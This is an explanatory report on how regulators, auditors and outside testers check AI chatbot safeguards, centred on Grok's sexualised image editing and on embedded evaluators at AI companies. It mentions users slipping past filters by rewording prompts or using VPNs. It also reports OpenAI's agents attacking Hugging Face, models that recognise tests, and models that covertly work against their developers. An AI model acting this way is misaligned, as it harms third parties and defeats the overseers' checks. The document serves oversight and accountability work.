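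Even a carefully repeated test can give different results depending on the account's type and location. X applied some of its restrictions only in places where the images were illegal, and Common Sense Media found that users got round them with virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country. Testers in London and Texas might get different answers at the same time. A behavioural audit (a structured outside test, which Ofcom has also used) therefore has to record where each account appeared to be and what the company believed about its owner's age.

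Publishing the prompts lets others check the work, but it also lets the company block those exact phrases. The refusal rate on the published set would then rise while reworded requests still succeeded, as happened with "put her in a bikini". Testers can keep part of the set private and compare results on the two parts. If the chatbot refuses the published prompts far more often than similar private ones, the company has probably done more to block those prompts than to improve the safeguard.

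Testing can also break a company's rules. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, which is roughly what a tester of safeguards tries to do, and a company can close the tester's account mid-study. X has been particularly hostile to outside research. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform blocked work by AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, on AI-generated sexual images. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over earlier research, partly for collecting data in breach of its terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed. Klasfeld says the US government has since sanctioned the centre's head, Imran Ahmed, over a study of hate speech on X.

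The safeguard that matters most to the public, the one against sexual images of children, is also the hardest for outsiders to test, because the test itself may be illegal. In most countries it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, including realistic AI-generated images, and a good motive is not generally a defence. A researcher who asked Grok for such an image to test the safeguard might commit the crime if Grok complied. According to Techdirt, police have arrested several people for making these images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. A researcher's request would look the same as theirs to an automated system. This is why the Center for Countering Digital Hate took steps to avoid viewing such material and studied images that other people had already made.

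### Legal protection for testers

In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception for this problem in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would allow authorised testers to check whether a model can produce child abuse images. These testers could include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images. The government said the tests could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The exception would help specialist bodies with secure facilities, but a newspaper or university group without authorisation would face the same risk as before.

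American federal law has no general exception for safety researchers who generate child abuse images. For other kinds of testing, Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies voluntarily promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to close those people's accounts. A company might worry that abusers would claim to be researchers when caught. The proposal partly addresses this by letting independent bodies such as universities vet applicants for protected access, and by judging other testers on how they behaved.

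Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the federal ban on circumventing digital locks so that they could test AI models for bias and other harmful output. In October 2024, the office declined to recommend one. It reasoned that the ban had not caused the account closures and restrictive terms the researchers described, so an exemption would not remove them.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a right to study publicly available data on the largest platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The right would help researchers count images Grok has already posted on X, as AI Forensics did, but it does not clearly cover opening an account on the standalone Grok site and sending it 435 forbidden requests.

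## Investigations by regulators

Regulators can order a company to hand over records that outside testers never see, including risk assessments and internal test results. In January 2026, after Grok produced a wave of sexualised images, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission each opened a case against X, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI. By early December, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had announced whether X had broken the law.

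### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. X replied on time. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, citing "deeply concerning reports" about Grok and describing no tests of its own. Three days later it welcomed the restrictions X said it had introduced, but continued to investigate what had gone wrong.

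One of the duties Ofcom is examining requires a platform to update its assessment of the risk from illegal content before it makes any significant change to its service, which can include loosening safeguards. X built image editing into the platform in December 2025. If that was a significant change, X should have a written assessment from before the launch. If the assessment is missing or dates from January 2026, X probably launched the feature without a proper review. If X did assess the risk of users undressing strangers in photos and rated it low, Ofcom can ask who made that judgement and on what evidence.

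The duty is less likely to apply to small changes. An engineer may weaken a safeguard by adding a line to Grok's prompt that tells it to assume good intent, but X could argue that one sentence isn't a significant change to a social network.

The public can't tell whether X wrote the risk assessment. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to someone who had asked about X's compliance, explains that platforms must complete a risk assessment but only have to submit it if Ofcom formally asks for it. Ofcom knew whether X had submitted one but refused to say. The Communications Act 2003 bars Ofcom from releasing information about a business that it obtained through its regulatory work, unless the business consents or a statutory exception applies. This exemption from disclosure is absolute, so Ofcom did not have to weigh the public interest.

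Ofcom sent X its first legally binding information requests the week after it opened the case. X must answer them accurately, completely and on time, or risk a fine. If Ofcom finds that X broke its duties, it can order changes and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a very serious breach continues, Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

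### What Ofcom tested and what it found

Ofcom also announced a study of X and of Grok on X for February and March 2026 in its *Transparency notice* (2023), a page it updates as it plans new research. Its researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices, record how the service worked, and have as little contact with other users as possible. Ofcom said the research was connected to its investigation. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* dates the announcement to 17 February.

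The audit began after X had restricted Grok, so it could show whether the new restrictions worked but not, directly, what Grok would have done in December. Ofcom would need X's records to reconstruct the earlier product. It has the power to demand them, which a newspaper that started testing in February would not have had.

Ofcom has published only one factual finding about X's safeguards from the investigation, the age-gate fault reported in its update of 14 October. Test accounts could have revealed such a fault, but Ofcom said only that it based the finding on evidence it had gathered. It also said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the case.

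Reuters' finding that Grok still sexualised photographs of its reporters' colleagues is therefore separate evidence that Ofcom has not publicly confirmed or rejected. The same is true of Gizmodo's tests and the estimates by researchers who counted Grok's images.

After X fixed the age gate, Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material and to handle complaints about such material, though it may return to these issues. The investigation still covers sexual images of children and intimate images of adults shared without consent, because both are illegal content.

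### Why the British case covers X but not standalone Grok

The Online Safety Act broadly covers services on which users can encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. X is in the first group. When a user tagged Grok under a stranger's photograph and Grok posted an altered version, other people on X could see it, so X had a duty to deal with the risk.

The same user could instead upload the photograph to Grok's own website and keep the result private. Ofcom says that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act, unless users can share them with others on the service or the images are pornographic. A private picture of a real woman in a bikini that Grok added would probably meet neither condition and so fall outside the Act.

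The rule on pornography would not help her much either, because it requires the provider to use age checks that keep children away from the material, whether or not the woman pictured agreed to it. In February, Ofcom was considering an investigation of xAI under this rule and was still demanding answers from the company about the risks Grok posed.

Data protection law covers more of the product because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data wherever a user uploads it. On 3 February, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation into X and xAI. The office is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, including whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Ireland's Data Protection Commission also opened a formal inquiry into X over Grok, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*.

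On 6 February, it also became illegal in Britain to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. The police can use that offence against the person who typed the request, but it gives Ofcom no new power over the chatbot.

### The European Commission's case

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess at least once a year the serious risks their services create, and to reduce those risks. A platform must also assess the risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request.

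The Commission opened its Grok case on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying functions that would critically affect those risks. The Commission presumably knows whether it received such a report, but it is harder to determine whether each function affected the risks enough to require one and whether X's assessment was adequate.

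The Commission had already asked X for information about Grok in September 2025, partly because of the chatbot's antisemitic posts that summer, according to SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. X therefore knew that a regulator was interested in Grok's output about three months before it gave its users one-click image editing.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although the chatbot was already posting on X before the images appeared. A report written before December 2025 could have discussed what Grok might publish, even though it could not have described how people would use the new editing button. Vergnolle concluded that Grok was either part of X or a related system that X had to include. X could argue that Grok is a separate service with its own provider, but that argument would be weaker for the @Grok account,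 which works inside X and publishes to its users.

She also criticises how X assessed the risk of child sexual abuse material. In one report X called the area "highly adversarial" but judged its controls sufficient and rated the spread of such material a "low risk item". Strong evidence that a company's controls work can justify a low rating, but X's reports did not cover Grok at all, even though X's main controls had to handle a new source of images once Grok could alter a photograph and post the result.

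Vergnolle overstates some of the evidence. She writes that Grok produced and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure was an estimate of sexualised images that appeared to show children. She also concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". The gap in X's risk reports doesn't show which happened, and safeguards were loosened only if guardrails were removed.

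### What a yearly audit could have caught

The Digital Services Act also requires each of the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the platform met its duties, including assessing risks. They can demand relevant data, enter premises and question the company. Their opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't positive, they recommend changes, and the platform has a month to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't.

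In principle, an auditor could catch a risk assessment that leaves out a chatbot, depending on whether the auditor accepts the company's description of the service. An auditor who carefully checks each feature on X's own list could still miss Grok. One who first opens X and lists everything a user can do there would be harder to mislead.

Audits also reach the public late. A platform has up to three months after receiving the audit report to publish it with its risk assessment, and may remove confidential information first. Readers might therefore not learn until autumn that a platform weakened a safeguard the previous winter. Even then, they may miss it if the company described the change only as an improvement to its image tools.

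The Commission can act without waiting for the audits. It can demand information, conduct interviews and inspections, and impose temporary measures while it investigates, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. It can end the case by accepting commitments from X or by finding a breach, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The law sets no deadline for that decision. The Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later, over advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and deceptive design. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still described the Grok investigation as a coming test of the law.

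### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain systems that create intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* and covers purpose-built "nudification" apps and some general image generators.

A provider such as xAI may not put a system on the EU market if forbidden images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them. The regulation's introductory text lists measures a provider could use, including refusal training, careful prompt design, filters, usage restrictions and detection of abuse. A company could therefore lawfully remove one safeguard if the others were still adequate.

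The rules on adult images would not cover much of what made Grok notorious. They ban realistic depictions of sexually explicit activity or of exposed genitals, buttocks, female breasts and similar intimate parts. They do not ban partial nudity that reveals none of these, so a picture of a stranger in an ordinary bikini would be allowed under these rules, although it could humiliate her and breach other laws. The ban could apply if Grok made the bikini transparent or so small that it exposed her buttocks.

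To establish that a chatbot breaks the rules, a regulator would have to show that users could repeatedly produce forbidden images without significantly modifying the system. Rewording a blocked request wouldn't be a significant modification, so a filter that stopped only a few exact phrases would be a poor defence. The regulator would also compare the safeguards with the state of the art. Reuters found that competitors' chatbots refused prompts Grok accepted, which is useful evidence for this comparison, although the tests predate the ban and included milder images.

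Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. To avoid using a real person's photograph in their test, he and his colleague Benjamin Shultz uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated one to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

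The experiment shows that these sites undress people in images on request. Because the person in the test image didn't exist, it doesn't show what the sites would do with a photograph of someone who had refused consent. Many sites relied on a checkbox for users to confirm that they had consent. That is unlikely to be enough, because under the regulation, a system intended for intimate images should reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process images or a legal way to test them with real photographs donated for the purpose.

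For child sexual abuse material, the regulation allows legitimate testing of a system's compliance where national law provides a defence. In countries with that defence, specialist testers could do work that would be risky for a newspaper. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, notes that the ban will also depend on national authorities monitoring compliance.

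National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification apps. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies had to comply while the Commission's guidelines on interpreting the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

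### Federal and state investigations in the United States

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how the companies tested for harm to children before and after release, how they approved characters, and how they made money from users' engagement. Full answers would show whether a company had repeated its safety tests after changing a chatbot, and whether the safeguards its staff wanted conflicted with a target for engagement.

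The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of an offence. The companies must reply, but the public sees only the questions unless the FTC publishes a report. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 but did not publish its staff report until September 2024. A chatbot company could replace its model several times in that time.

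In September 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC also has a more recent inquiry into AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. When the FTC investigates particular companies for possible violations, it can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand. The inquiry's existence is not evidence that any of the companies loosened a chatbot's safeguards.

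The FTC would normally have to show deception or unfairness to act against a company for loosening a safeguard. If a company promised parents that its chatbot blocked sexual conversations with children and then quietly removed the block, the promise could be deceptive. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a company that openly offered lawful erotica to verified adults, even if the company's safety team had objected.

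California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his investigation of xAI on 14 January 2026. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing sexual images of people without their consent, and sexual images of children. The letter gave Bonta's interpretation of the law and was not a court ruling. His office can subpoena records and testimony, but state law generally forbids officials from disclosing confidential business information they obtain this way. More may become public if an investigation leads to a lawsuit, as happened in New Mexico's case against Meta.

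| Authority | What it can compel | What it has made public | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Complete and accurate answers to information requests | The duties at issue, the age-gate fault and the narrowing of the case | Most private image-making on standalone Grok is outside the Online Safety Act |
| European Commission | Company records and access for inspections | The duties at issue and the opening of the case | The case concerns Grok's functions within X |
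| FTC | Written reports, and documents and testimony in investigations | The companies and questions in its companion-chatbot study | It needs a deceptive or unfair practice to bring a case over weak safeguards |
| California's attorney general | Documents, answers and testimony | The opening of the investigation and the letter to xAI | He must show a breach of law that his office can enforce |

### Repairs and commitments without a finding

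Regulators often get a company to change its product before they decide whether it broke the law. X quickly repaired its age gate, which protected children sooner than a contested decision would have. But the public did not learn how long the fault had existed or whether anyone at X had warned about it.

A company can also agree to let a regulator monitor it. In May 2026, Ofcom (2026) accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content, including a promise to provide performance data every quarter for a year. Digital Policy Alert lists these commitments in the same timeline as the Grok investigation, but they do not concern Grok's images. In July, the Commission approved X's action plan to address breaches of the Digital Services Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan presumably concerned the breaches behind the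 earlier fine, since the Commission had not ruled on Grok.

Quarterly reporting would be more useful for a chatbot than a single promise to improve. If X had to run a fixed set of disallowed image requests every three months and report Grok's refusal rate, Ofcom could tell if the safeguards were later loosened, even if X did not announce the change. The public would still see the figures only with X's consent or through a published decision.

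## Independent audits with access to company records

Regulators can demand a company's records but often can't publish them. In an independent audit, an outside body uses internal records to check whether the company meets a stated standard, and usually publishes at least its conclusions. Several AI companies began admitting outside evaluators in 2026, mostly to study dangerous AI agents and catastrophic risks. None of the assignments announced so far is mainly about what a chatbot may say or draw.

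### What records add to outside tests

Suppose an outside tester finds that a chatbot's refusal rate on undressing requests fell from 95% to 90% between March and May. An auditor with access to the company's version history could find out whether engineers had retrained the model, edited the system prompt or relaxed a filter. If the company had kept the March version, the auditor could also run new prompts on it to get a baseline, which outside testers usually lack.

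Internal test results would show whether the company knew about the change before users did, and approval records would show who accepted it and whether the safety team objected. She would still need to interview staff, because people often give warnings in meetings, as some of X's safety staff reportedly did over Grok.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for this kind of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. She may miss rare failures, and she can't study the parts of a system separately, so she may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

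Casper and his co-authors want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access to the model's internal workings lets an auditor search systematically for inputs that defeat a safeguard, or retrain the model slightly to see how easily its refusals disappear. "Outside-the-box" access covers material including training data, documentation and the company's own test results. The second kind is probably more useful in a dispute about loosened restrictions, since a model's internal workings don't show who approved a change.

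*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should at least include black-box tests, because they work on any model, reveal less of the company's technology, and show how the system behaves in practice. The two papers are compatible. An auditor who read only xAI's acceptable use policy and approval records could easily have concluded that Grok refused requests it was granting.

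Evaluators have since added arguments based on what happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm inside the company long before outsiders test the final version, and that much of the risk depends on the procedures and monitoring around the model. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring.

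### Levels of assurance

"Audit" can describe anything from a week of tests to years of continuous inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The proposal comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, who had led the OpenAI readiness team that the company disbanded in October 2024.

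At level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company provides. Higher levels give them more time and access and reduce their reliance on the company's claims. At level 4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. AVERI recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

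A level describes how closely an auditor looked, so readers also need to know what she examined. A level 4 audit of protections against biological weapons could entirely omit a company's rules on sexual images.

In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators instead try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. Apollo designed this approach for AI models that covertly work against their developers, but it would also suit chatbots. For example, an auditor could test the claim "Grok does not undress real people" if the company had agreed to make it.

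### METR's review at OpenAI

The fullest public example of inside access came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and a third from Redwood Research who was working for METR under contract. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions under which they worked.

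They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned two days, at the end of July, but invited them back twice in August after they questioned how it had assembled the data and noted that the data was incomplete. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI staff also answered questions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments.

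OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

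OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They disclose that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced their editing. They stand by their substantive conclusions. A reader can reasonably trust the account of what the agents did while allowing for some politeness towards OpenAI.

The review did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims. They also lacked a small part of the agents' communications, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

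Sources differ on the dates the review covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later.

The review could establish what the agents did, but it didn't examine which managers had known about the risk, so it can't show whether executives ignored the emailed warnings that The New York Times later reported. Someone investigating a chatbot whose safeguards had been loosened would need fewer transcripts and more approvals and internal messages.

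A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent review. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and suggested requiring it by law after serious incidents.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

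An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access inside a company. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit them and give them "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles gives companies time to fix problems before publication.

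Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two anonymous people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in their negotiations. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One of the sources said Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed by 8 October.

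A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require limited redactions. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and much wider access.

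OpenAI announced four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Their assignments and conditions differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessment, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with office space and internal access; no company veto over findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | First-tier access; needs approval to publish |
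| Faculty, owned by Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and whether models behave as intended | Paid by Anthropic; early stage |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement-learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems | Sets its own priorities within the selected run and agreed access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' intentions | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
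| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to ordinary chatbots because it covers OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. In a similar review, future auditors might ask why the company's tests missed a sycophantic update like the one to GPT-4o. Transluce's examples do not include refusals of sexual requests.

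Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and can order OpenAI to change course, so even unpublished findings could have some effect.

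The conditions on staff interviews are stricter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had dismissed a safety warning in a meeting, and nobody had written the warning down, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm the account before publishing it. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

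OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. An employee who wants to report that a safety team has lost its influence might well not be on the approved list, and involving OpenAI would identify her to the company.

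Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She worried that assessors would miss what employees tell one another. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and that OpenAI acted without being legally required to, but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

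Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the original pledge, but it too excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details if they matter enough, after internal approval. Excluding privileged material could hide some approvals of content rules from METR, as legal privilege can hide them from the other side in a lawsuit.

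GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate disagreements. Quarterly reports would suit chatbots, whose restrictions can change several times a year. But the paper focuses on how companies use AI internally, so its three priority areas are monitoring internal agents, controls on those agents, and model alignment.

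### Audit duties in law and voluntary schemes

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The requirement, part of SB 315, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026). From 2028, these companies must hire an auditor every year to check whether they complied with the Act and to assess their internal compliance controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

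The Act requires each company to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor therefore checks the company largely against its own promises, though the Act sets the subjects the framework must cover. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The company must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

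A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a substantially modified frontier model. These duties could reveal that a company has weakened its protections against biological weapons, but the risk assessments involved concern catastrophes. A decision to let a chatbot write erotica, or to stop it from ending conversations about suicide, would almost always fall outside them.

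California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require published frameworks and transparency reports about catastrophic risk (DLA Piper, 2026). Neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, so a company that used none would have to say so.

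Two other Californian bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to outside checks. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would help a developer defend itself in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct, but it did not require any company to hire one.

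SB 813 could have covered looser content rules if a certifying body had included them in its standard. It would also have given companies a reason to seek a lenient certifier. AB 1405 might have improved the quality of any chatbot audit a company chose to commission.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most capable models. Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators assess these models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The evaluations cover a model's risks and the company's measures against them, but the code does not call for a yearly audit of everything the company does.

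The code lists four systemic risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also asks signatories to look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A change that made a chatbot manipulate millions of users might count as a systemic risk, and a regulator could argue that mass-produced intimate images do too. A modest loosening of safeguards probably would not count. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

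The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has the weakest obligations but includes all three companies behind the main chatbots in dispute: Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The accord is voluntary, and a company could satisfy that wording with a narrow test of one model.

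| Scheme | Who is audited | Standard | How often | What becomes public | Does it cover a looser content rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The Act, including the company's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | High-level summary of the audit | Almost never, unless it raises catastrophic risk |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | No audit standard | No audit | Framework and transparency reports | Almost never |
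| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | Developers that seek certification | Set by the certifying body | Set by the certifying body | Depends on the certification plan | Possibly |
| California AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | Nobody is obliged | Conduct rules for auditors | When a company commissions an audit | A register of auditors | Only if the client includes it |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit standard | No audit | Framework and transparency reports | Almost never |
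| EU code of practice | Signatories' most capable models | The code and the company's framework | Tied to model assessments, with exceptions | Summaries where needed | Only if it creates a systemic risk |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | No detailed common standard | No fixed interval | Left largely to company and evaluator | Only if the parties include it |

The yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are more likely to cover ordinary chatbot content, but only where the chatbot is part of a very large platform.

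### Whether a yearly audit would have caught Grok's changes

Grok is a useful test of how Illinois' audit duty would have worked if it had already applied to xAI in 2025, because former staff and public records give rough dates for several changes that year. xAI reportedly relaxed its labelling rules on sexual material by summer, and it built image editing into X in December.

If the audit covered the calendar year, the auditor would have started reviewing the full record in January 2026, when newspapers were already reporting on the images. If the audit year ended on 30 June instead, with three months for the work and 30 days to publish, a summary could have appeared at the end of October, about two months before the scandal. It might have described the change in labelling, but not the image-editing launch, which hadn't happened yet.

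Scope would have been a bigger obstacle than timing. xAI's framework dealt with catastrophic risks, so an auditor checking compliance with it would have asked how xAI tested for dangerous biological knowledge, but could have completed the audit without testing Grok's photo editing.

An auditor might have noticed the problem indirectly while examining internal controls. If she had sampled prompt changes, she could have found the weakness in code review behind the unauthorised edit of May 2025 and recommended better approval records. Whether she sampled them would have depended on how closely she thought they related to catastrophic risk. Better records would have helped later investigators but wouldn't have stopped an executive from approving the December launch.

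The standard is another problem, because a company can comply fully with a framework that permits the harmful behaviour. If xAI had asked the auditor to audit it against its acceptable use policy instead, she would have found a rule against depicting people's likenesses in a pornographic manner. But that policy governs what users do. xAI could have argued that it had made no promise about what Grok would refuse, and that a picture of a woman in a bikini wasn't pornographic.

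An audit under the Illinois rules would therefore probably have missed the undressing images. It would have been much more likely to uncover Devin Kim's concerns about biological weapons, because an auditor would have asked to see test results and the rules for scoring them.

To catch the image problem, an audit would have needed a written rule on pictures of real people, a test of Grok everywhere users could reach it, and a review before xAI offered image editing to everyone on X. None of these requires new science, but a company would have to accept a standard that covers everyday harms and an audit when the product changes rather than at the end of the year.

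### Who pays, who chooses and who can end access

METR and Transluce do not accept payment for their reviews, but both depend on companies for access. METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that have provided access and free model use. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. This funding makes it easier for METR to publish findings that a company dislikes, but it can't replace access if the company withdraws it.

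Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

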